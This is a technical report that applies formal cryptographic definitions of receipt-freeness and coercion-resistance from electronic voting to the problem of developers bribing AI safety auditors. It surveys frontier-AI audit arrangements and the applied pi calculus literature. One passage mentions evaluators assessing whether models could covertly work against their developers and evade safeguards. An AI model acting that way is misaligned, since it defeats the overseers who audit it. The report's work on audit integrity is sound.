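# Voting definitions of coercion-resistance and the bribery of AI safety auditors

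## The bribery problem and the idea borrowed from voting

An AI safety audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by an outside person or organisation. This report calls everyone who does this work an auditor, though many call themselves evaluators or assessors. The auditor's verdict helps a board decide whether to release a model, a customer choose a supplier, or a regulator decide whether to step in. Real verdicts run to many pages of qualified findings, but for thinking about bribery it is usually enough to treat a verdict as a pass or a fail.

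A developer whose model would fail an honest audit might offer the auditor money to pass it. If the auditor complies, the public gets a false certificate, meaning a published pass for a system that should have failed. The usual remedies focus on the auditor: choosing honest people, forbidding them to own shares in the company, and punishing anyone who takes money. Another approach focuses on the developer and examines whether it can check that it got the verdict it paid for and, if it can't, whether the bribe is still worth offering.

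Vote-buyers have the same difficulty, and cryptographers have worked for more than thirty years to increase it. They have designed voting protocols under which a voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. They have also defined that property exactly in the applied pi calculus, a formal language for describing processes that exchange cryptographic messages. It is an open question whether those definitions can also express what it means for an AI auditor to be hard to bribe. Nobody appears to have published this application of them, so the steps that adapt them to auditors are new derivations and have not had the same scrutiny as the voting definitions.

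### Why the secret ballot works against vote-buying

Secret voting existed in ancient Greece and Rome, but the Australian colonies introduced the modern form in 1856. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) explains that before then, each political party could print its own ballot paper, and the paper's size and style revealed the vote. A vote buyer only had to watch which paper went into the box. The Australian system made all ballots identical and had voters mark them alone in a booth.

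Suppose a buyer offers a voter $50 to vote for Smith, but she prefers Jones. With party-printed papers, the buyer can watch her vote and pay only if she votes for Smith. With the booth, she can promise to vote for Smith, vote for Jones and collect the $50 anyway. Her promise is worthless because nobody can catch her breaking it, so a buyer who thinks ahead keeps the money. This works even without a law against bribery, as long as the voter is willing to lie to the buyer.

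The argument has limits even in elections. Some voters will vote as agreed even in the privacy of the booth, because they feel bound by a promise or don't care who wins. The booth stops the buyer from making payment depend on compliance. That is often enough to prevent the deal, but Ali and Murray (2016) note in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* that vote-buying persists in some developing countries.

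These limits also apply to auditors, and they matter more there. Secrecy can defeat a bribe only if the developer believes that an auditor might take the money and fail the model anyway. Such an auditor would be slightly odd, corrupt enough to accept a bribe but scrupulous enough, or frightened enough of later exposure, to report the truth. These auditors don't have to be common, as long as the developer cannot rule them out and the doubt lowers what it is willing to pay.

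### Privacy, receipts and coercion

A polling booth gives voters what the literature calls vote-privacy, meaning that an observer cannot tell who cast which vote from anything the election reveals. This protects voters who want to keep their votes secret, but it does little to stop those who want to sell them.

A voter can photograph her marked ballot in the booth and send the picture to the buyer. The picture is a receipt, which is any evidence that lets a voter convince someone else of how she voted. With receipts, the buyer can again withhold payment until he has proof of the vote. To prevent this, a voting system must make the voter unable to give up her own privacy. This property is called receipt-freeness, and it is stronger than ordinary vote-privacy because the vote must stay private even if the voter afterwards hands over every secret she has.

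A photographed ballot is not a perfect receipt, because a receipt must rule out the possibility that the voter voted another way. In many places, polling staff will replace a spoiled ballot. A voter there can mark a ballot for Smith, photograph it, say that she made a mistake, and cast a new one for Jones. A buyer who knows this should not be convinced by the photograph, since a voter who obeyed and a voter who cheated could both have sent it.

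Receipt-freeness deals with a buyer who waits outside and asks the voter for evidence later. A more active buyer gives her orders while she votes. He might tell her to tear a corner of the ballot in a particular way and have a friend look for that tear at the count, or he might stay on the phone with her in the booth. A voting system is coercion-resistant if the voter can still vote as she likes, without detection, even when someone sends her instructions and messages during the vote. To do this, she must be able to pretend convincingly to obey. Ali and Murray rank coercion-resistance as the strongest of the three properties, since a coercion-resistant system is also receipt-free, and a receipt-free system also keeps votes private.

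The names came out of a mistake in early electronic voting. Researchers had designed systems that gave each voter a receipt with which she could find her vote on a public bulletin board and confirm that the organisers had counted it. Ali and Murray recount that in 1994 Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out that the receipt would also let her prove her vote to a buyer, and introduced the term "receipt-freeness". Niemi and Renvall made the same observation independently. Several later designs dropped the receipts. In 2004 the cryptographer David Chaum brought them back in masked form, so that a voter could check that her ballot was on the board without being able to show anyone what it said. Voting papers call these masked slips "receipts" too, although they can't be used to prove a vote to a buyer.

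Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson named coercion-resistance in 2005. They argued that a coercer can do harm without learning how anyone voted. He can stop a voter from voting, take her credentials and vote in her place, or order her to vote at random. A coercer who orders enough of a rival's supporters to vote at random scatters votes that the rival would have received. The auditing counterpart of forced abstention is an auditor who drops the assignment and publishes nothing, which may satisfy a developer that cannot buy a pass.

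### Who audits frontier AI at the end of 2026

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies build. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed defining an audit of these companies as a process in which outside experts, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, which should hold up even against a developer who tries to deceive the auditor. Bribery is a separate danger from deception, because a bribed auditor knows the truth and misreports it.

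On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not say who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a stake in stricter rules, but the accord is only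 one page long, which leaves little room for definitions.

Two of the signatories have since given outsiders access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, now have "employee-like access" inside the company, which also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace. On 5 November, METR published the team's findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information.

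OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for several of them. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme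 falls far short of this.

Two features of this scene matter for bribery. The pool of auditors is so small that METR works inside both companies, and auditors such as METR and Apollo report under their own names. A developer that bribed one of them to write a favourable public report would not need a receipt, because it could check that the auditor had delivered by reading the report. The idea from voting applies only to a different arrangement, in which several auditors form a panel, each gives a separate verdict, and the public sees one combined result.

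### A deal, a threat and an expectation

People use the word "bribe" for several kinds of improper influence, and hiding the auditor's verdict works better against some of them than others.

The simplest form of bribery is an explicit deal in which the developer gives the auditor money, or something worth as much, in return for a false pass. Both sides know the terms and want the trade to go through, so the auditor will help the developer check that it got what it paid for. Secrecy is therefore useless against such a deal if the auditor can choose to break it. A corrupt auditor will show the developer any draft, recorded vote or message from another panel member that they are able to share.

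A developer can instead threaten to sue the auditor, cut off access to its models or end the contract if the auditor returns a failing verdict. A threatened auditor would rather not comply and has good reason to welcome secrecy, which lets it report honestly and deny it afterwards. But a successful threat may cost the developer nothing, whereas a bribe costs money each time it succeeds. A developer that cannot see which panel member voted to fail its model can threaten all of them at once, and if they all give in, it never has to carry out the threat.

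An unspoken expectation of future business can also influence an auditor. Nobody proposes anything, but the auditor knows who pays the fees and can guess which verdict the client would prefer. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how this worry can arise without any misconduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that neither exists yet. The sums can be even larger. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

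Secret verdicts help somewhat against such expectations, because they make it harder for a developer to tell which auditors were lenient and reward them with more work. But the developer can still judge by an auditor's reputation, or by how awkward the questions were during the audit. And with no agreement to enforce, the developer may never need proof of an auditor's verdict.

A favourable report can mislead without any corrupt verdict. Desai describes a developer that hires a firm for a narrow assessment and gets a good report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system. Every statement in such a report could be true. No definition of bribery-resistance will cover this case, because the auditor did the agreed job honestly.

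### Where a panel of auditors differs from an electorate

Even for an explicit deal, the comparison with voting depends on several conditions that an election meets and an audit may not.

In formal definitions of coercion-resistance, the voting booth becomes a private channel, a line of communication that the briber cannot watch. Auditors who work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers may have no such channel. They could in principle submit a verdict from home, but by then the developer may have seen which tests they ran, what the results were and how they reacted.

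An election also has many voters, so the totals usually don't reveal how any one person voted. If a panel of three passes a model unanimously, everyone knows how each member voted, and cryptography can't hide it. The voting definitions avoid this problem by assuming a second honest voter who votes the opposite way, so that the totals don't reveal the first one's vote. That is a mild assumption for an electorate, where people often disagree, but a much stronger one for auditors. Auditors are supposed to report a fact rather than a preference, so competent ones who examine the same dangerous model should mostly agree that it fails. The clearer the case, the less likely it is that an honest colleague will give the opposite verdict and so hide how the first auditor voted.

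Instead of paying for one auditor's verdict, the developer may also promise every member of the panel a bonus if the model passes. It needs no receipt from anyone, because the result is public. This would be a poor use of money in a national election, because a single voter almost never changes the outcome and so has little reason to change her vote for the bonus. The bonus gives an auditor on a panel of three more reason to change her vote, because one member can often change the panel's result.

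Finally, auditors have to explain their decisions and voters don't. Much of an audit's value lies in the evidence, the reasoning and the name of someone who will answer for it. Keeler and Smyth describe a related tension in elections, between keeping votes secret and letting the public verify the outcome, and argue that modern cryptography can deliver both. But the public verifies only that the organisers collected and counted the votes correctly. Unlike a vote, an auditor's verdict can be wrong, and if a model passes and then causes a disaster, people will want to know which auditors passed it.

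## The formal definitions of receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance

The private channel and the counterbalancing voter both appear in the definitions in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2009). Its definitions of receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance both compare an election in which the voter obeys the coercer with one in which she deceives him, and require that he cannot tell which one he is watching. In this literature, a "coercer" may buy votes or make threats. The paper uses the applied pi calculus to define "an election" and "cannot tell" exactly.

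### Enough applied pi calculus to read the definitions

The calculus dates from 2001, and the standard account is now *The Applied Pi Calculus* (Abadi, Blanchet and Fournet, 2016). In the calculus, names stand for keys, random numbers, communication channels and other atomic things. A term is a name, a variable, or a function applied to other terms. For example, $enc(m,k)$ is the message $m$ encrypted under the key $k$.

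The functions don't compute anything. A list of equations, the equational theory, determines which terms are equal. One equation is enough for encryption with a shared key:

$$dec(enc(x,k),k)=x$$

One equation makes decryption with the right key return the message. No equation covers decryption with the wrong key, so the result is a term that is useless to the attacker. A hash function has no equations at all, so nobody can recover its input from its output.

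Processes send and receive terms:

| Process | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| $0$ | Nothing |
| $in(u,x).P$ | Waits for a message on channel $u$, calls it $x$, then runs $P$ |
| $out(u,M).P$ | Sends $M$ on channel $u$, then runs $P$ |
| $P \mid Q$ | Runs $P$ and $Q$ side by side |
| $!P$ | Runs as many copies of $P$ as anyone needs |
| $\nu n.P$ | Creates a new name $n$ that only $P$ knows, then runs $P$ |
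| $if\ M=N\ then\ P\ else\ Q$ | Tests an equality and continues accordingly |

The restriction operator $\nu$ can create a secret key or a private channel. Abadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that sends a message and a secret password together on a public channel. The receiver accepts any message that arrives with the right password, so an attacker who listens on the channel can copy the password and attach it to his own message. If the process also restricts the channel, the attacker can't listen and the attack fails. In the voting definitions, a restricted channel serves as the polling booth.

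The attacker is any process that runs alongside the protocol, and a frame records the messages he has received so far. In the frame $\nu k.\{enc(m,k)/x\}$, he has one message, which is $m$ encrypted under a key $k$ that he doesn't have, and he can refer to this message as $x$. Two frames are statically equivalent, written $\approx_s$, if they contain the same variables and every equality test that the attacker can build gives the same answer on both. He can build tests from the messages he has, public names and the available functions, but not from restricted names such as $k$.

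Suppose that everyone knows a vote must be $a$ or $b$, and the attacker sees it only in encrypted form. The two possible frames are

$$\varphi_a=\nu k.\{enc(a,k)/x\} \qquad \varphi_b=\nu k.\{enc(b,k)/x\}$$

and they are statically equivalent, because without $k$ he has no test that separates them. Now the voter sends him the key too:

$$\psi_a=\nu k.\{enc(a,k)/x,\ k/y\} \qquad \psi_b=\nu k.\{enc(b,k)/x,\ k/y\}$$

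The test $dec(x,y)=a$ succeeds on $\psi_a$ and fails on $\psi_b$, so the frames are no longer equivalent. With the key, the same encrypted vote is now evidence of how the voter voted.

A frame is only a snapshot, and processes also act. A process that sends $n$ on channel $p$ and one that sends it on channel $q$ both start with an empty frame, yet anyone listening on $p$ can distinguish them. Labelled bisimilarity therefore compares behaviour as well as knowledge. It pairs up the states of two processes $A$ and $B$ so that, for every pair:

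- their frames are statically equivalent;
- if $A$ takes an internal step, $B$ can take zero or more internal steps and reach a state paired with $A$'s new one;
- if $A$ sends or receives a message in the attacker's view, $B$ can match that action, perhaps with internal steps before and after, and again reach a paired state.

The same must hold with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. Abadi and colleagues proved that this relation coincides with observational equivalence, under which no attacker interacting with the two processes can tell them apart. The theorem is useful because nobody can try every possible attacker. Their proof takes several dozen pages, and *A simple proof of the coincidence of observational and labeled equivalence* (Mironov, 2025) gives a much shorter one. Since the two relations are the same, $\approx$ can stand for either.

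### Vote-privacy

An election consists of voters and officials who run side by side and share some private channels, which the list $\tilde n$ names:

$$\nu\tilde n.(V_1 \mid \dots \mid V_n \mid A_1 \mid \dots \mid A_m)$$

The $V$s are voters and the $A$s are honest officials. Corrupt officials don't appear, because they belong to the attacker. An analyst can therefore change which officials the protocol trusts by moving them in or out of the formula. Let $S$ be the same election with a gap where two honest voters, Alice and Bob, should be. Write $V_A\{a/v\}$ for Alice's process with her vote $v$ set to $a$. A protocol has vote-privacy if, for all votes $a$ and $b$,

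$$S[V_A\{a/v\} \mid V_B\{b/v\}] \approx S[V_A\{b/v\} \mid V_B\{a/v\}]$$

In words, no attacker can tell whether Alice voted $a$ and Bob voted $b$, or the other way round.

Bob is the counterbalancing voter, whose opposite change keeps the totals the same. Without him, every protocol that announces a result would fail the definition. He has to be honest, since a corrupt Bob would tell the attacker his vote, and the attacker could subtract it from the total. If everyone but Alice is corrupt, no protocol can hide her vote once the totals are announced.

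### Receipt-freeness

So far Alice has kept her secrets to herself. To model a voter who sells them, Delaune and colleagues define a transformation that turns any process $P$ into a version, $P^{ch}$, that reports to the coercer on a channel $ch$. Whenever $P$ creates a new piece of data, such as a key or a random number, $P^{ch}$ also sends it on $ch$. It does the same with all data that $P$ receives. For example,

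$$(\nu r.\,out(u,M).P)^{ch} = \nu r.\,out(ch,r).\,out(u,M).P^{ch}$$

The transformation forwards data to the coercer but never channels, so Alice can tell him everything she saw in the booth but can't let him send or receive messages in her place.

The random numbers used to encrypt votes count among the secrets because they can prove how someone voted. Keeler and Smyth give a toy example of ElGamal encryption with a prime of 23, a base of 5 and a public key of 8. A voter encrypts a vote for candidate 2 with the random number 3 and gets the pair (10, 12). If she later reveals the 3, anyone can check that $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$ and $5^2 \times 8^3 \bmod 23 = 12$. A vote for candidate 1 with the same random number would have given (10, 7), so the 3 is a receipt for her vote.

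Let $a$ be the vote Alice wants to cast and $c$ the one the coercer wants. A protocol is receipt-free if, for all such votes, there is a process $V'$ that Alice could run instead of obeying, such that

$$\nu ch.(V' \mid\ !in(ch,x)) \approx V_A\{a/v\}$$

$$S[V_A\{c/v\}^{ch} \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[V' \mid V_B\{c/v\}]$$

The process $!in(ch,x)$ receives and discards everything Alice sends to the coercer. The upper line means that, apart from what she tells him, $V'$ behaves exactly like an ordinary voter casting Alice's own choice, $a$. The lower line compares two elections. On the left, Alice obeys, votes $c$ and hands over her true secrets while Bob votes $a$. On the right, she votes $a$ and hands over the false evidence that $V'$ produces, while Bob votes $c$. The coercer must be unable to tell the two elections apart. Bob's vote again keeps the totals equal.

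Receipt-freeness requires only that Alice have one successful way to lie about her vote. A protocol can publish a great deal about her ballot and still be receipt-free, as long as she can invent a story consistent with what it publishes.

### A protocol that fails

Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta published a voting protocol in 1992 that keeps votes private but isn't receipt-free. They didn't design it to be. It uses a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: $commit(v,r)$ hides the vote $v$, and the random key $r$ opens it. It also uses blind signatures, which let an official sign a document without reading it. Alice votes as follows:

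1. She picks a random key $r$ and computes the commitment $commit(v,r)$.
2. She disguises it with a random blinding factor $b$, signs the result and sends it to an administrator.
3. The administrator checks that she may vote, signs the disguised commitment and returns it. She removes the disguise, which leaves her with the administrator's signature on the commitment itself.
4. She sends this anonymously to a collector, who publishes a numbered list of all the commitments after the deadline.
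5. She finds hers on the list and anonymously sends the collector its number and $r$. The collector opens the commitment and publishes the vote.

Anonymous sending and blinding together separate Alice's name from her vote. The relevant equations are

$$open(commit(v,r),r)=v \qquad unblind(blind(m,b),b)=m$$

Now suppose that the coercer wants a vote for $c$, and Alice forwards her secrets as the transformation requires. He receives $r$ and $b$. He has also seen the message in step 2, because it travelled on a public channel, and her signature shows that it is hers. Call the disguised commitment inside it $e$. He computes

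$$open(unblind(e,b),r)$$

and checks whether the answer is $c$. If Alice obeyed, it is.

If she wants to vote $a$ instead, the upper condition of receipt-freeness requires her to commit to $a$ like any ordinary voter, so $e$ is $blind(commit(a,r),b)$. To fool the coercer, she would need false values $r'$ and $b'$ for which

$$open(unblind(blind(commit(a,r),b),b'),r')=c$$

No such values exist, because in the equations only the true $b$ removes the disguise and only the true $r$ opens the commitment, and then the answer is $a$. No process $V'$ can satisfy both conditions, so the protocol isn't receipt-free. The opening key is the receipt, and the blinding factor ties it to Alice's signature. Even $r$ alone would be good evidence if she handed it over before step 5, because nobody else could have known it then.

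A later protocol by Okamoto repairs this by giving Alice's commitment a trapdoor, an extra secret with which she can compute a false key that opens the commitment to any vote she likes. She sends the true key to a trusted official over a private channel and gives the coercer a false one. Delaune and colleagues show that this version is receipt-free. But a coercer can still defeat it by making the commitment himself, keeping the trapdoor and ordering Alice to use his commitment. She can't open it to a vote of her own, and he would notice if she swapped it for another.

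### Coercion-resistance

A second transformation, $P^{c_1,c_2}$, captures that attack by letting the coercer give orders as well as receive reports. Alice still sends him her new and incoming data, now on $c_1$. But whenever she would send data to anyone else, she waits for a message from him on $c_2$ and sends that instead. He also tells her which branch to take at every "if" in her program.

If this relay replaced $V_A\{c/v\}^{ch}$ in the definition of receipt-freeness, every protocol would fail regardless of its security. A coercer who controls all of Alice's messages might make her vote for a third candidate $d$, but Bob's vote in the deceptive election is fixed at $c$, so the totals would differ. *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2006) first dealt with this by introducing a new relation between processes. The 2009 article returns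 to ordinary equivalence and restricts the coercer instead.

It represents his orders by a context, which is a process with a gap for Alice: $C=\nu c_1.\nu c_2.(\_ \mid P)$. The process $P$ gives the instructions. The channels $c_1$ and $c_2$ are private between $P$ and Alice, and $C$ may not use any of the election's private channels $\tilde n$. The definition considers only contexts that satisfy

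$$S[C[V_A\{?/v\}^{c_1,c_2}] \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[V_A\{c/v\}^{ch} \mid V_B\{a/v\}]$$

The question mark is there because Alice's own choice of vote has no effect when the coercer supplies her messages. In words, this proviso means that his orders, when she follows them, amount to voting $c$ and giving up her secrets. A protocol is coercion-resistant if there is a process $V'$ such that, for every $C$ satisfying the proviso,

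$$\nu ch.(C[V'] \mid\ !in(ch,x)) \approx V_A\{a/v\}$$

$$S[C[V_A\{?/v\}^{c_1,c_2}] \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[C[V'] \mid V_B\{c/v\}]$$

The upper line means that Alice votes $a$ even while answering the coercer's messages. The lower line means that nobody can tell whether she relays his orders faithfully or only pretends to, as long as Bob again votes the opposite way. The same $V'$ has to work against every permitted $C$, so Alice needs a way to deceive the coercer that doesn't depend on guessing his instructions in advance.

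The proviso solves the counting problem, but it excludes coercers who order Alice to stay at home or make her vote at random. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson had both attacks in mind when they named the property, and a protocol can meet this definition while being vulnerable to either.

### Why each property implies the weaker one

Delaune and colleagues establish the ranking of the three properties with two short proofs.

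Suppose that a protocol is coercion-resistant. Choose a very unimaginative coercer, whose context $C$ feeds Alice the messages that an ordinary voter for $c$ would send and reports all her secrets on $ch$. He satisfies the proviso, so there is a $V'$ that deceives him. Now treat $C[V']$ as a single process that Alice runs by herself. She plays both parts, issuing the orders and evading them, and sends the resulting evidence to the real coercer. The upper condition of receipt-freeness holds for $C[V']$ because it is the same as the upper condition of coercion-resistance. The lower one follows by joining the proviso to the other equivalence:

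$$S[V_A\{c/v\}^{ch} \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[C[V_A\{?/v\}^{c_1,c_2}] \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[C[V'] \mid V_B\{c/v\}]$$

For the other proof, start from the lower condition of receipt-freeness and let a process swallow everything on $ch$ in both elections. Equivalent processes stay equivalent when the same thing happens to both. An obedient Alice whose reports go nowhere is simply Alice voting $c$. On the other side, the upper condition allows $V'$, with its reports swallowed, to be replaced by Alice voting $a$. That leaves

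$$S[V_A\{c/v\} \mid V_B\{a/v\}] \approx S[V_A\{a/v\} \mid V_B\{c/v\}]$$

which is vote-privacy. Neither implication runs backwards: the protocol of Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta has vote-privacy without receipt-freeness, and Okamoto's later one has receipt-freeness without coercion-resistance.

### What the model takes for granted

The first large assumption is that the cryptography is perfect. An attacker can do only what the equations allow, so he never guesses a key or exploits a weak random number generator. Abadi and colleagues wonder whether their treatment of hash functions is "too strong and simplistic" compared with real algorithms. A proof in this model rules out mistakes in a protocol's design, which are common and easy to miss, but it is little evidence that the underlying cryptography is strong.

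The private channel is harder to guarantee, because it depends on people and places. If a protocol relies on one, the definitions give the coercer no access to it. His context can't name the channel, and Alice's reports can't pass it on. This is reasonable for a supervised polling booth but much less so for someone voting at home, and even a coercer who isn't there may be able to check on her. *Expanding the Toolbox*, by Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, shows how he could order a voter to post a commitment to her ballot on a blockchain and let the next block determine whether she must open it for checking or cast it. If she has prepared the wrong ballot, he catches her half the time without watching her.

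The model also treats the coercer, the corrupt officials and the dishonest voters as a single attacker, so they share everything they know and always believe each other. Real conspirators might not, since a vote-buyer could doubt a bribed official who tells him that Alice cheated, especially if the official wants a larger bribe. The assumption makes the definitions stricter than they need to be, which is usually safer than making them too lenient.

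The remaining assumption makes the definitions too lenient, because equivalence depends on what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose that only Alice and Bob vote, and the result is one vote for $a$ and one for $c$. The coercer told Alice to vote $c$. If he knows that Bob nearly always votes $c$, he will conclude that Alice defied him. Under the definitions, she still counts as safe because Bob could have voted $a$. Later definitions use a number, δ, to measure how much the coercer can infer.

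### A definition made for automatic checking

Other researchers have proposed many alternatives, but according to *A formal framework for modelling coercion resistance and receipt freeness*, few had tried to work out how they relate to one another. The definitions that do include probabilities also have problems. *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance* (Haines and Smyth, 2019) examined four definitions and found only one suitable, and that one requires burdensome calculations. Two of the alternatives are similar enough to Delaune and colleagues' definitions to show the drawbacks of the choices Delaune and colleagues made.

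Backes, Hriţcu and Maffei, in *Automated Verification of Remote Electronic Voting Protocols in the Applied Pi-calculus* (2008), wanted a definition that software could check. ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols written in the calculus, can prove that two particular processes are equivalent, but it can't try every coercer context $C$. They also wanted to cover internet voting, where ballots travel on public channels and a coercer who is given a voter's login secrets can cast her vote himself.

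Their obedient Alice registers, gives the coercer her secrets and abstains. Their deceptive Alice registers, gives him fake secrets and votes for her own choice, $v'$. To balance the totals, Bob votes $v'$ when Alice obeys and abstains when she deceives. The totals can still differ, because the coercer may use the secrets to vote. His vote counts if the secrets are real but silently disappears if they are fake, and he could notice the difference.

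To fix this, Backes and colleagues add a third participant, the extractor $E$, which finds the coercer's vote among the ballots and holds it as $z$:

$$S'[V_A^{coerced} \mid V_B(v') \mid E[0]] \approx S'[V_A^{cheat}(v') \mid V_B^{abs} \mid E[out(votes,z)]]$$

$S'$ is the original election, except that the officials also pass the ballots to the extractor. On the left the extractor adds nothing to the published votes, and on the right it adds the vote that the coercer thinks he cast. The extractor, which no real election contains, stands in for a third voter whose behaviour the coercer can't predict, and extra conditions restrict it to that role. The analyst has to write a suitable extractor for each protocol, which takes some care.

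In return, the definition covers forced abstention. Backes and colleagues say that a protocol is immune to it if

$$S[V_A(v) \mid V_B^{abs}] \approx S[V_A^{abs} \mid V_B(v)]$$

so that nobody can tell which of the two voted and which stayed at home. They prove that coercion-resistance in their sense implies this immunity, which implies vote-privacy, provided in each case that at least one more voter abstains. It also implies their version of receipt-freeness, with the extractor again standing in for a third voter. Using ProVerif, they then produced the first automated proof that the protocol of Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson is coercion-resistant, for any number of honest and corrupt voters. Orders to vote at random remain outside the definition.

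### A definition based on what the coercer knows

Küsters and Truderung (2018) attribute much of this complexity to observational equivalence. This equivalence requires the two elections to match step by step, so the balancing votes have to be built in from the start. In *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, which extends a 2009 conference paper, they instead compare complete histories of an election, which they call runs.

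The coercer gives Alice a program $v$ to follow. She has a goal $\gamma$, the set of runs in which she gets what she wants, such as a counted vote for her candidate. Another set, $\alpha$, contains the runs in which the definition promises protection. A system is coercion-resistant in $\alpha$ with respect to $\gamma$ if, for every $v$, she has a counter-strategy $v'$ such that:

- for every run in $\alpha$ where she follows $v$, some run where she follows $v'$ looks the same to the coercer;
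- for every run in $\alpha$ where she follows $v'$, some run where she follows $v$ looks the same to the coercer;
- every run where she follows $v'$ belongs to $\gamma$.

The coercer therefore never knows whether Alice obeyed, and she always reaches her goal. Honest voters may vote differently in the two matching runs, so the definition doesn't need a Bob or an extractor. It allows the coercer to give any order, including to stay at home. Under mild conditions, Alice doesn't need a new plan for each order, because it is enough to find a counter-strategy against a coercer who has her forward all messages to and from him. Like Delaune and colleagues, though, Küsters and Truderung ignore probabilities.

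The extra generality affects whether an existing protocol counts as coercion-resistant. Delaune and colleagues had shown that a version of a protocol by Lee and others was coercion-resistant. In that protocol, each voter posts a signed ballot on a public board. Küsters and Truderung point out that a coercer can forbid Alice to post anything and check the board for her signature. He can also give her a ballot containing an invalid vote that nobody else would choose, and have a corrupt official watch for it at the count. Küsters and Truderung block this second attack by requiring proof that a ballot contains a valid vote, but their version still can't prevent forced abstention.

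A counterbalancing voter is still needed, however. If the coercer orders a vote for candidate $a$ and the published result shows no votes for $a$, he knows that Alice disobeyed. No counter-strategy can prevent this, so $\alpha$ must exclude runs in which no honest voter chose $a$. For Civitas, a remote voting system based on the protocol of Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, $\alpha$ needs more conditions. Each candidate must receive a vote from some honest voter, another honest voter must register and then abstain, and another must cast a ballot with invalid credentials. Honest voters have no reason to cast such a ballot, so Küsters and Truderung suggest that an official could cast a few at random to provide the necessary noise.

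They also consider a coercer who targets several voters at once. Each victim must then choose her counter-strategy without knowing who the others are. Protection for one voter usually extends to many, but only if the analysis allowed for dishonest voters. They found a protocol that protects a single coerced voter if no voters are dishonest, but fails when two are coerced. Even when protection does extend, it can require more honest votes as the number of coerced voters grows. To protect $k$ coerced voters in Civitas, their theorem assumes at least $k$ honest votes for every candidate.

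## Rewriting the definitions for auditors

The voting definitions have already been adapted for doctors. Drug companies can profit by paying doctors to prescribe their products. In *Formal Analysis of an E-Health Protocol*, Dong, Jonker and Pang (2018) defined what it means for a doctor to be unable to prove what she prescribed. They then tested a Belgian system whose designers had wanted to prevent such bribes. Prescribing is closer to auditing than voting is, because a prescription and an auditor's verdict are both expert judgements, while a vote expresses a preference.

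### Doctors and drug companies

De Decker and colleagues published the Belgian system in 2008. A prescription passes through several hands:

1. The doctor proves to the patient that she holds a valid medical credential, without revealing her name. The patient identifies himself just as anonymously.
2. She writes the prescription and attaches a commitment to her pseudonym, a sealed envelope like the one in Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta's voting protocol. She signs the bundle and gives the patient the key to the envelope.
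3. The patient takes everything to a pharmacist, who checks it and hands over the medicine.
4. The pharmacist forwards the prescription to an administrator, who recovers the doctor's pseudonym and collects the money from the patient's insurer.

The published description left eight points open, including whether doctors get a new credential for each consultation and whether outsiders can watch the messages. Dong and colleagues first assumed the least secure answer to each.

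Their definition of privacy is vote-privacy with doctors in place of voters. For receipt-freeness, let $p$ be the drug that the company is paying for and $q$ the one that the doctor thinks right. With some detail left out, the main condition is

$$S[\,!D_A \mid D_A\{p\}^{ch} \mid D_B\{q\}] \approx S[\,!D_A \mid D' \mid D_B\{p\}]$$

On the left, the doctor prescribes $p$ and gives the company all her secrets. On the right, she runs $D'$, which prescribes $q$ and gives the company false evidence that she prescribed $p$, while a second doctor makes the opposite change.

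The new element, $!D_A$, stands for the doctor's other consultations. Unlike a voter, who votes once, a doctor sees many patients with different illnesses and can't give them all the same drug. The company therefore buys a particular prescription, and the doctor reports only on that one. If the company buys several, the definition requires equally many opposite prescriptions from honest doctors.

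Dong and colleagues don't extend the definition to coercion-resistance. They argue that a drug company can't write the prescription itself, because it hasn't examined the patient, and that a doctor who forwarded an unsuitable one would risk serious legal consequences. They concede that the company could still supply other inputs, such as the random number used in a commitment.

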